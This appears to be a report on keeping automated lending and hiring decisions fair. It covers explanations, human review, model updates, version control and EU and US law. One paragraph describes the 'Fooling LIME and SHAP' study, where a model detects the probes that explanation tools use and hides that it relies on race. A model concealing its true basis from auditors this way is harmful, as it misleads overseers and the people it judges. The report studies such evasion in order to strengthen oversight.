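An explanation can reveal unfairness if the model directly uses group membership, but it is much less useful when the model relies on a proxy, such as a postcode where most residents belong to group B. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Navita Goyal, Connor Baumler and colleagues (2024) found that explanations helped people detect direct bias but not bias through a proxy. In both cases, explanations also tended to make people agree more with the model's biased decisions. Telling people about the model's bias and about the link between the proxy and the protected group helped them recognise indirect bias and decide more fairly. Providing that information requires first measuring how the model treats each group, as an audit does.

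Explanations can also reassure people without good reason. Hatherley cites experiments in which explanation methods produced plausible results for untrained models, and others in which too much information made users overconfident. In some cases, people made worse decisions with an explanation than with the model's output alone.

A dishonest owner can exploit these weaknesses. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial variations of a real case, many of which don't resemble any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that could recognise these artificial cases. It based its predictions for real people in the COMPAS data on race alone, but used a harmless feature for the artificial cases. LIME then reported the harmless feature as the main influence. A lender could hide its use of postcodes in the same way.

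One response to update opacity is to use models simple enough to need no separate explanation, such as short decision trees or points formulas. Anyone with the old and new versions of a points formula can see what changed. Hatherley thinks simple models may often be the best option for important decisions until better remedies exist. He argues that they often perform as well as complex ones, despite the usual objection that they are less accurate, and that a slightly less accurate model may still lead to better decisions if its users understand it.

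Using a simple model doesn't solve every problem described here. The hypothetical lender's advice went out of date even though its model was a points formula with only three entries. Publishing the formula also wouldn't show how it affects group B, because that depends on who applies.

### What EU law requires

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). The Court held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough for the person to challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.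 A counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, may be enough. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

The judgment covers only the procedure actually used, so a lender that has since retrained its model would need records of the old version to answer truthfully. But the Court did not require companies to say how long a counterfactual will hold, to warn people when an update overturns it, or to honour it. The lender could therefore comply with the ruling by telling the applicant that $4,000 less debt would have been enough, and still reject the same person with that lower debt a year later.

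## Whether human review catches unfair decisions

Suppose an applicant repays $4,000 of debt as the lender advised, but a newer version of the model rejects them again. They may want a person to review the case. Many laws and company policies rely on such reviews to catch unfair decisions. How well this works depends on what reviewers can see and whether they disagree with the model when they should.

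### Four kinds of review

"Human review" can refer to four quite different arrangements:

| Kind of review | What the reviewer sees | What they can catch | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | Each application, with the model's recommendation | Factual errors and unusual circumstances | Gaps between groups |
| Review of flagged cases | Applications that meet a rule, such as a score near the threshold | Mistakes of the kind the rule looks for | Mistakes the model makes with confidence |
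| Appeal | Cases that rejected applicants bring, with any new evidence | Wrongful refusals of people who appeal | Wrongful refusals of everyone else, and mistaken approvals |
| Oversight of the whole system | Results for each group and each version | Gaps between groups and changes over time | Circumstances that make a single decision wrong |

The rule that Bilionis and colleagues tested, which passes unfamiliar cases to a clinician, is an example of flagging.

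A loan officer who reads one file at a time can't see a gap between groups. Suppose an update cuts the lender's approval rate for good applicants in group B from 80% to 70%. The lender then refuses 40 more of them each year, among about 600 refusals. An officer who read every file would come across fewer than one of these extra refusals a week, and each could look defensible, because some good applicants always fall below the threshold. The officer also can't tell that last year's version would have approved the same application, unless the lender still runs that version and shows them its decision.

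Someone who oversees the whole system can make both comparisons. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that although this kind of oversight can handle many decisions, it detects harm to individuals late.

### Whether people correct biased advice or copy it

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for job interviews. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Four of the candidates were men with similar qualifications. Two of them were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI system.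 The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extremely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extremely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

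Participants showed almost no racial preference in these jobs when they worked alone, but when the recommendations were moderately biased, they copied that bias nearly exactly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. When the recommendations were extremely biased against white candidates, these people were 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without recommendations.

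Participants had little reason to overrule the AI because the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so the experiment doesn't show that people would accept a clearly worse candidate. But if a model always prefers one group among equally qualified people, its choices would look just as reasonable to a recruiter who sees one vacancy at a time.

Professionals with money at stake resisted advice more in a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they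 picked someone who had done well.

A third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often, but even when a model's output clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The generic model's bias still affected the outcome. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

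The paper concludes that professionals followed the generic model more when it agreed with their own prejudices. Its results don't clearly support this, since personal preferences influenced choices about as much with either model as without one. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override a model.

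Checking reviewers' accuracy may not reveal that recommendations have influenced them. A reviewer's decisions depend on how well they can tell good cases from bad and on how much evidence they require before acting. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which recommendations changed how much evidence people required without making them better at telling cases apart. Experts were as susceptible as novices. A loan officer who began to require more evidence before approving a loan would wrongly refuse more people and wrongly approve fewer, so the total number of mistakes might stay the same.

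Telling reviewers about a model's bias might help them decide more fairly, but a recent experiment provides only weak evidence for this. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to decide invented parole cases. Each person decided 8 cases alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with advice and a chart of the AI's supposed bias. The average gap between their refusal rates for Black and white prisoners was 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 19 with advice, and 14 with advice and the chart.

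However, the researchers recorded only the size of each person's gap, not its direction, so chance inflates the average, as in the audits described earlier. Someone who tossed a coin for every case would have average gaps of 27, 20 and 14 points over the same numbers of decisions. The longer series of cases could therefore explain the entire fall. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect of series length, which is hard to reconcile with the coin-toss figures.

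### Judges who override risk scores

Judges who receive risk scores often overrule them. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, judges in one trial followed the recommendations of a tool called the PSA 70% of the time, and several later studies also found frequent overrides. Some judges made better decisions than the algorithm. But the review reports longer sentences for Black people, and suggests that racial bias may explain some of the overrides.

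Overrides can widen the gap between groups even if each one seems justified. The invented lender's model refuses 440 people in group A and 560 in group B. If loan officers reverse 10% of the refusals in group A and 5% in group B, perhaps because they find group A's explanations more familiar, they approve another 44 people in A and 28 in B. The selection-rate gap then grows from 12 points to 13.6.

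A system with a locked model and human reviewers can also change, because the reviewers may change how they use the model's scores. Stevenson (2018), cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a new risk tool and then drifted back towards their old habits. An audit in the tool's first year would have described a practice that later faded.

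### Green's critique and the replies to it

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) is the best-known case against relying on reviewers. Green examined 41 policies and identified two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they can't. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the system.

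Several replies accept much of the evidence but try to specify when oversight can work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that overseers need enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and suitable intentions. A loan officer who must meet a daily quota, or who needs a manager's permission for each override, may lack more than one of these. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* argues for designing institutions to account for the possibility that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives.

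Other researchers want regulators to require proof that human oversight works. Their article in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also gives examples of successful oversight, including child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's errors.

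Such successes suggest that Green's first claim is too strong as a general rule, but they don't weaken the demand for evidence about each arrangement. That evidence can go out of date when the model changes.

### What an update does to reviewers' knowledge

People who work with a model for long enough learn where it tends to err, and an update can make that knowledge misleading. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Online workers labelled objects as defective or not with help from an AI called Marvin, and gradually learned which kinds of object it got wrong. The researchers then updated Marvin for some workers.

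A compatible update, which introduced no new kinds of error, improved the team's performance. An incompatible update made Marvin more accurate overall but wrong about objects it used to get right. Until workers learned the updated Marvin's new weaknesses, their teams did worse than teams that kept the older version.

For example, suppose the invented lender's old model is right 90% of the time for salaried applicants, who make up three-quarters of the total, and 50% of the time for self-employed ones. A loan officer, who is right 80% of the time for either group, has learned to accept the model's answers for salaried applicants and to decide the self-employed cases personally. An update then raises the model's accuracy to 90% for self-employed applicants but lowers it to 50% for salaried applicants who have just changed jobs, a group that makes up 15% of all applicants.

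| | Model alone | Model and officer |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 87.5% |
| New version, officer keeps the old habits | 84% | 81.5% |
| New version, officer has learned its weaknesses | 84% | 88.5% |

Until the officer adapts, the lender makes 120 more mistakes per 2,000 applications than before, even though its model has improved. If people in group B change jobs more often, more of these mistakes will affect them.

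Hatherley warns that such drops could be dangerous in medicine in the period just after an update. In lending, that period could last a long time, because lenders learn the outcomes of loan decisions late or not at all. If the lender retrains the model every quarter, the officer may still be learning one version's weaknesses when the next arrives, often with no explanation of what changed.

### When reviewers' decisions train the next version

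Lenders and employers sometimes train a new model to reproduce their staff's final decisions. Good corrections then improve the model, but prejudiced ones make it worse. In the example above, overrides widened the lender's gap from 12 points to 13.6. A new model that reproduced those approval rates would start with the wider gap. If officers again reversed 10% of refusals in group A and 5% in group B, the gap would reach 14.9 points. Replacing the officers at that stage would not remove the bias, because the model would already have learned it.

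Training on repayment instead avoids copying the officers' decisions directly. But officers still influence whose repayment the lender observes, so the selective-labels problem remains.

Something similar may have happened at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, which stopped showing recruiters the names and photographs of candidates in 2021. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that its recommendation software, introduced in 2023, suggested women less often than men. They think the software may have learned this from the earlier period, when recruiters could see who was a woman. Jobindex did not retrain it during the 27 months of the study, so any bias it had learned would have remained.

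### Time and the choice of cases

Careful review takes a lot of time. An officer who spent 20 minutes on each of the invented lender's 1,000 refusals would need 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. At one minute per file, roughly the time that participants had for each qualified candidate in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the review would take 17 hours. Green notes in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

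A better model may also make reviewers less attentive. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using a higher-quality one. The researcher called this "falling asleep at the wheel".

Lenders can save time by reviewing only some cases, but the choice of cases affects who benefits from review. If officers see only applications near the threshold, they can't help self-employed people whose scores are wrongly far below it. Adding a random sample of refusals would show how often officers disagree with decisions that would otherwise go unreviewed.

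Appeals depend on applicants coming forward. The lender wrongly refuses 120 good risks in group A and 80 in group B. If 30% of those in A appeal but only 15% of those in B do, and a perfect reviewer approves every appeal, the lender ends up approving 86% of good risks in A and 83% in B. The two rates were equal before the appeals. The wrongly refused people in B who appealed still benefited, and a lender could reduce the gap by making appeals easier.

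### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if a law authorises them, if they are necessary for a contract, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

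These rules may apply even when a human has a nominal role in the decision. In the *Schufa* case (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness, describes the ruling as one of those that linked fairness to human intervention.

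Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include most software for recruitment and for scoring individuals' credit. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the temptation to rely on the system too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

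Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a lender could combine several of the arrangements described above. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or specifically requires the lender to retest its reviewers after an update.

### Where review has helped

Jobindex provides some of the best field evidence that reviewers can reduce a model's bias. Its software suggests 100 candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters can use the list or search the database themselves. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies and divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

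| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top suggestions, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| – from the list itself | 0.79 |
| – from their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together produce the fairest results. But recruiters chose when to use the list, and may have used it more for some kinds of job than others. The software's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters used the list, which implies roughly 0.68 for the others. Much of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 could therefore come from differences between the jobs.

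The improvement from 0.71 to 0.79 is more convincing because it comes from comparing the software's suggestions with recruiters' choices from the list for the same vacancies. The figures don't show whether the recruiters also chose better candidates, since the study did not measure how well candidates would do the job.

Several features of the work may have helped. The recruiters were responsible for the final selection and could look beyond the software's list. They could not see candidates' names, photographs or recorded gender in the search results. The ratio rose with the attention they gave to candidates on the list, from 0.65 among those they saw to 0.74 among those whose details they opened and 0.79 among those they contacted. Careful reading may have contributed to this rise, but the figures don't prove that it did.

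The experiments suggest two further ways to help reviewers. People in the *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* experiment kept a steadier standard without a recommendation, so a lender could give its officers the evidence for and against approval and let them decide. The lender can also correct the model before anyone reviews its output. In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, fair advice removed the professionals' preference for one sex, but a warning about the generic model did not stop its bias from affecting their decisions.

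Langer (2026) recommends measuring how often overseers detect and override wrong outputs, and revising the oversight arrangements as results come in. A lender could do this by adding past applications with deliberately wrong recommendations to its officers' work, and repeating the test after each system update. If officers caught 60% of the planted errors before an update but only 30% after it, they would need time and training before the lender could rely on their review again.

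## Rules for changing a system already in use

A lender can retest its reviewers after an update only if it knows the update happened and can tell the versions apart. Developers have controls for this that apply before, during and after a release. Some laws now require some of these controls.

### From fixed versions to rollback

The first control is to fix each version of the system. Developers give each release a number that covers everything that can alter a decision, including the model, the threshold and any prompt, and they change none of it without issuing a new number. A system that learns continuously can still follow this rule if what it learns affects decisions only when developers release a new version.

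The version record should also cover equipment and data from outside the system. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, describe a breast-cancer screening AI that stayed the same while the scanner's software changed. The new software altered the images slightly, and the share of women recalled for further tests tripled.

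A new version then has to pass a fairness test, and when samples are small, the result depends heavily on how the pass mark is defined. Suppose an update would approve 80% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 70% in group B, and the lender tests it on 100 such applicants from each group. If the lender blocks an update only when the gap is statistically significant, this one passes about six times in ten. The lender could instead require convincing evidence that group B's approval rate is no more than 5 percentage points lower. That rule almost always blocks the unfair update, but it also blocks an update with no gap nearly four times in five. With 1,000 creditworthy applicants from each group, the update with no gap passes about seven times in eight, but the lender in this example would need two and a half years to receive that many from group B.

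The next step is a shadow test, in which both versions score every new applicant but only the old version's decisions take effect. If the update flips 10% of decisions, the two versions would disagree about 17 people in a month, and the lender can see immediately who they are and which groups they belong to. The lender can't see whether the new version is right to approve people the old version refuses, because their outcomes stay hidden.

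Gradual release fills part of that gap. The new version decides for a random tenth of applicants, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. Over a year, a tenth would include about 100 people in group B, 40 of them good risks, which is far too few to measure a modest difference but enough to notice a collapse in approvals. The draw has to be random because releasing the update to one branch at a time would confuse its effect with differences between the branches' applicants.

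The lender can use logs to rerun past decisions. For each decision, it needs the application as the system received it, the version number, the score and what staff then did. It also has to keep the old versions working. With a language model, it should also store the answer, because a rerun may give a different one. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that this information often doesn't exist in usable form, or is in technical documents that the people who need it never see.

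Rollback means returning to an earlier version. Suppose a faulty update cuts approvals among group B's good risks from 80% to 70%, and the lender reverses it after three months. By then the lender has wrongly refused about ten more people than it would have under the old version, and the rollback doesn't help them. The lender doesn't know which refusals were mistakes, but it can run the old version on the applications refused in those months and reconsider everyone it would have approved. Rollback would not have helped the breast-screening system, because its model had never changed and it needed new thresholds for the new scanner software.

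### Algorithms that can decline to return a model

Developers can build the fairness test into the learning algorithm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed this in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019). They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a function *g* that is above zero when a model is unacceptably unfair, and chooses a tolerated failure rate *δ*. If *a*(*D*) is the model that the algorithm returns from data *D*, the algorithm must satisfy

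Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

For the invented lender, *g* could be the true-positive-rate gap minus 5 points, with *δ* at 5%. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to find an accurate model that seems likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the other part to calculate an upper limit on the model's gap, at 95% confidence.
4. If the limit is 5 points or less, it returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution.

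With 100 good risks from each group in the second part, the upper limit is about 9 points above the measured gap, so a model passes only if group B happens to come out at least 4 points ahead. With 1,000 from each group, a measured gap of 2 points is small enough to pass.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach by predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Ordinary methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, while the Seldonian algorithms kept the difference in prediction error between men and women within the chosen limit.

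The 5% in the guarantee is the chance that a run returns an unfair model, not the share of returned models that are unfair. If every candidate had a gap just over the limit, about five in a hundred would pass, and all five would be unfair. The risk also adds up over time. A lender that retrains every quarter for five years runs the test 20 times, so its chance of releasing at least one unfair model could reach 64%. Developers who keep adjusting a failed model and testing it on the same data raise the risk further.

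A lender that finds no solution is also at risk, because it must either keep the old version, which may no longer be fair to current applicants, or decide cases some other way.

The guarantee also assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the data. Given enough data, the earlier model that approved 90% of qualified salaried applicants but only 50% of self-employed ones would have passed the test. Its true-positive-rate gap still reached 10 points once more of group B's qualified applicants were self-employed, and more data at the time of the test would not have prevented this.

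Giguere, Metevier and colleagues extended the method to some shifts of this kind in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022). The user states how far the mix of applicants may move, and the algorithm tests each model against the worst mix in that range. If the lender allowed for a salaried share as low as 50% in group B, the model would have to approve at least 70% of qualified self-employed applicants to keep the gap within 5 points. The guarantee fails if the mix moves outside the stated range, or if people within each job category change, for instance because a slump makes them less likely to repay.

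### When an update makes a new system under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to carry out a conformity assessment before release. This is a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Suppliers of hiring and credit software do this check without an outside examiner.

Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines a substantial modification as a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment of a substantially modified system. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's system takes on the supplier's duties.

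It is hard to say which ordinary updates meet this definition. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, works through the case of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs:

| Change to the tool | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it for promotions, feeds it staff reviews and adds video analysis | Probably |
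| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance across groups | Unclear |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the supplier's settings | Unclear |
| The supplier replaces the underlying language model, which changes accuracy considerably | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

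The unclear cases include some of the most common kinds of update. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on them. CERRE suggests that the guidelines could list changes that count and changes that do not, as European guidance on medical software already does.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a system that keeps learning after release does not need a new assessment for changes that the supplier fixed in advance and documented. Changes that staff make by hand, such as yearly retraining, may also be exempt, because only a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment and the definition of that term covers only unplanned changes. A supplier that describes its plans broadly in its first assessment will therefore seldom have to reassess.

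Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, doubt that anyone can specify such changes in advance. In general, nobody can foresee how a deep learning model will adapt to new data. They know of no technique that limits in advance how much a given amount of further training will change a model's behaviour, and are sceptical that one will appear soon.

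This objection is strong when a plan specifies how the new model will behave, but weaker when it specifies a test the model must pass. A lender could state that it will retrain every quarter on the same kinds of data and release a version only if the true-positive-rate gap is convincingly below 5 points. It would not need to know in advance what the next model will look like. It is still unclear whether regulators will accept such a plan.

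The definition also applies to only one system at a time. CERRE describes a hospital where a surgical risk score feeds a second system that monitors patients after their operations. A planned update improves the risk score for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores on a different scale from those it was tested with and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it and neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The same could happen to a lender whose model uses a credit bureau's score.

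### Feedback loops and monitoring after release

Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loop with suitable measures. In the policing example, this could mean discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover, with a larger share discarded in areas that are patrolled more. The provision doesn't cover a locked lending model, because it has stopped learning, even though its refusals damage applicants' credit records and so change the pool of people it later assesses.

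Article 72 applies to both locked and adaptive systems. The supplier must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life and check that it still complies. The Act doesn't specify how often to measure gaps between groups or how large a gap is too large. It originally required the Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

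The same amendments make it easier to measure gaps. Previously, only suppliers of high-risk systems could rely on the Act to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. Organisations that use these systems now can too, as can suppliers and users of other AI systems, though the new provision does not require any of them to look for bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and it is allowed only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, which could make it hard to rerun a fairness test years later.

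Most of these rules have yet to take effect. The amendments moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and other uses that the Act lists. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, interprets a significant change as a substantial modification, and a recital in the original Act also treats the two as equivalent in substance. This test is hard to apply to older systems because they have no first assessment showing which changes the supplier had planned. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason not to change a system's design. A private lender that releases a model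 in November 2027 and never changes its design could avoid the new duties indefinitely, even if its applicants change greatly.

### Plans that a regulator approves in advance

The FDA itself examines planned changes to medical devices. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to market a device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will make and validate them. Rotalinti and colleagues note that it also covers how to reverse an update that makes the device worse. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In 2022, Congress gave the agency the power to authorise these plans.

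Few manufacturers seem to have retrained their devices before such plans became common. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that manufacturers reported retraining fewer than 2% of FDA-cleared AI devices on new data, and reported new functions or marketing claims for nearly a quarter. The count relies on what manufacturers disclosed, so it may miss some retraining.

The same paper reports that models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays lost up to 0.18 in AUC at new hospitals, and that retraining on a hospital's own data regained up to 0.23. But the retrained models did considerably worse at the original hospital. A change control plan that allowed the same update at every hospital could therefore help some patients and harm others.

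### Hiring rules in New York, Colorado and California

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race and ethnicity or, for tools that give scores, the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary, but no result counts as a failure. The law also does not require a new audit after an update, so an employer that updates its tool every month could have one version audited and use eleven others before the next audit.

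Many employers have published nothing. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The researchers could not tell how many of the others broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that their software falls outside it. An employer with an embarrassing result may also prefer to publish nothing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

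Colorado's 2024 AI law required organisations using high-risk systems to assess them every year and again within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification". As in the EU, changes that a system made by learning did not count if someone had specified them in advance and documented them. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 while lawmakers argued over its content, so the 2024 text is a poor guide to what companies there must now do.

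California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that state discrimination law covers automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the related records for four years. They don't require an audit, but a court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, and how recently. An employer that tested only last year's version of a tool, even if it tested it well, would therefore have a weaker defence of this year's version. By comparison, the AI Act requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short to learn whether a one-year loan was repaid.

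California's privacy regulations require businesses to assess the risks of using automated systems for important decisions about people, and to revise the assessment within 45 days of a material change. From 1 January 2027, businesses using these systems will have further duties, including notifying the people affected. The regulations exempt data covered by federal financial-privacy law, which excludes much of lending.

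### The Workday litigation

Discrimination law applies to every version of a system, but it is usually enforced only after someone has suffered harm and sued. The most prominent American case is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023. Workday makes software that many employers use to process job applications, and Derek Mobley alleges that its screening tools discriminate on grounds including age.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin said the critical issue was whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on this group, and that common evidence could settle this even if employers gave the system's recommendations different weight. Workday stated that its software had processed about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the relevant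 period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. People had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs (2026), one of the law firms bringing the case.

On 22 June 2026, Lin let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead. MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026) explains that these claims can cover applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from California. HR Dive reports that Lin allowed a disability claim based on asthma and cancer survivorship and dismissed some other claims.

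None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. The court applied a low standard when it grouped the age claims (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and Workday can ask it to reverse that step once both sides have exchanged evidence. Changes to the software could matter then, because the age claim covers applications since September 2020. If Workday's tools changed substantially in that time, evidence about one version may be of little use in judging another. But pooling all versions could hide a disparity, as pooling positions did in the pymetrics records.

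### Whether to lock the system

The simplest way to control updates is to forbid them. A lender that locks its model treats identical applicants alike in March and December, retraining does not invalidate its advice to rejected applicants, and what its reviewers have learned about the model's mistakes still applies. Auditors can also pool many months of decisions about a single version. If a gap appears, they can rule out a change in the model as the cause.

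But a locked system can become unfair without any update, as the earlier cases of group B's job losses and the surgical risk models showed. Ferrario and Hatherley reject a complete halt to updates because the world changes and a fixed system gradually stops fitting it. Locking also preserves any unfairness the system started with.

The objection rules out permanent locks, but not temporary ones. A lender could lock each version long enough to audit it, then decide whether to replace it. The larger lender in the earlier audit example needed about four months of applications to measure its true-positive-rate gap. If it locks each version for at least that long and monitors selection rates in the meantime, it can eventually learn how each version treated both groups, although hidden outcomes will limit what it can measure. It would still need an exception for emergencies, such as a recession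 that suddenly makes the model inaccurate for one group.

### Which rules reach an update between two audits

Suppose a company audits a system in January and updates it in March, and the new version treats one group worse. What happens next depends on where the company is and what the system does:

| Rule | Effect of the March update | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, hiring and credit (from December 2027) | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose; monitoring in any case | The supplier assesses itself |
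| FDA change control plan | Goes ahead if it follows the authorised plan | Covers only medical devices |
| New York City's hiring law | None until the next yearly audit | No pass mark, and weak enforcement |
| California's privacy rules | Revised risk assessment within 45 days of a material change | Exempts much financial data |
| California's employment rules | The January test becomes weaker evidence in the employer's defence | No duty to test |

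Most of these rules also depend on the company noticing that the update matters. If it never compares the two versions, it may treat the March release as routine maintenance and reassess nothing. Private lawsuits have the same problem, since a rejected applicant rarely knows that an update took place. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact, the theory behind the Workday age claim, to enforce civil rights law. Private lawsuits may therefore matter more in the United States than they did before.
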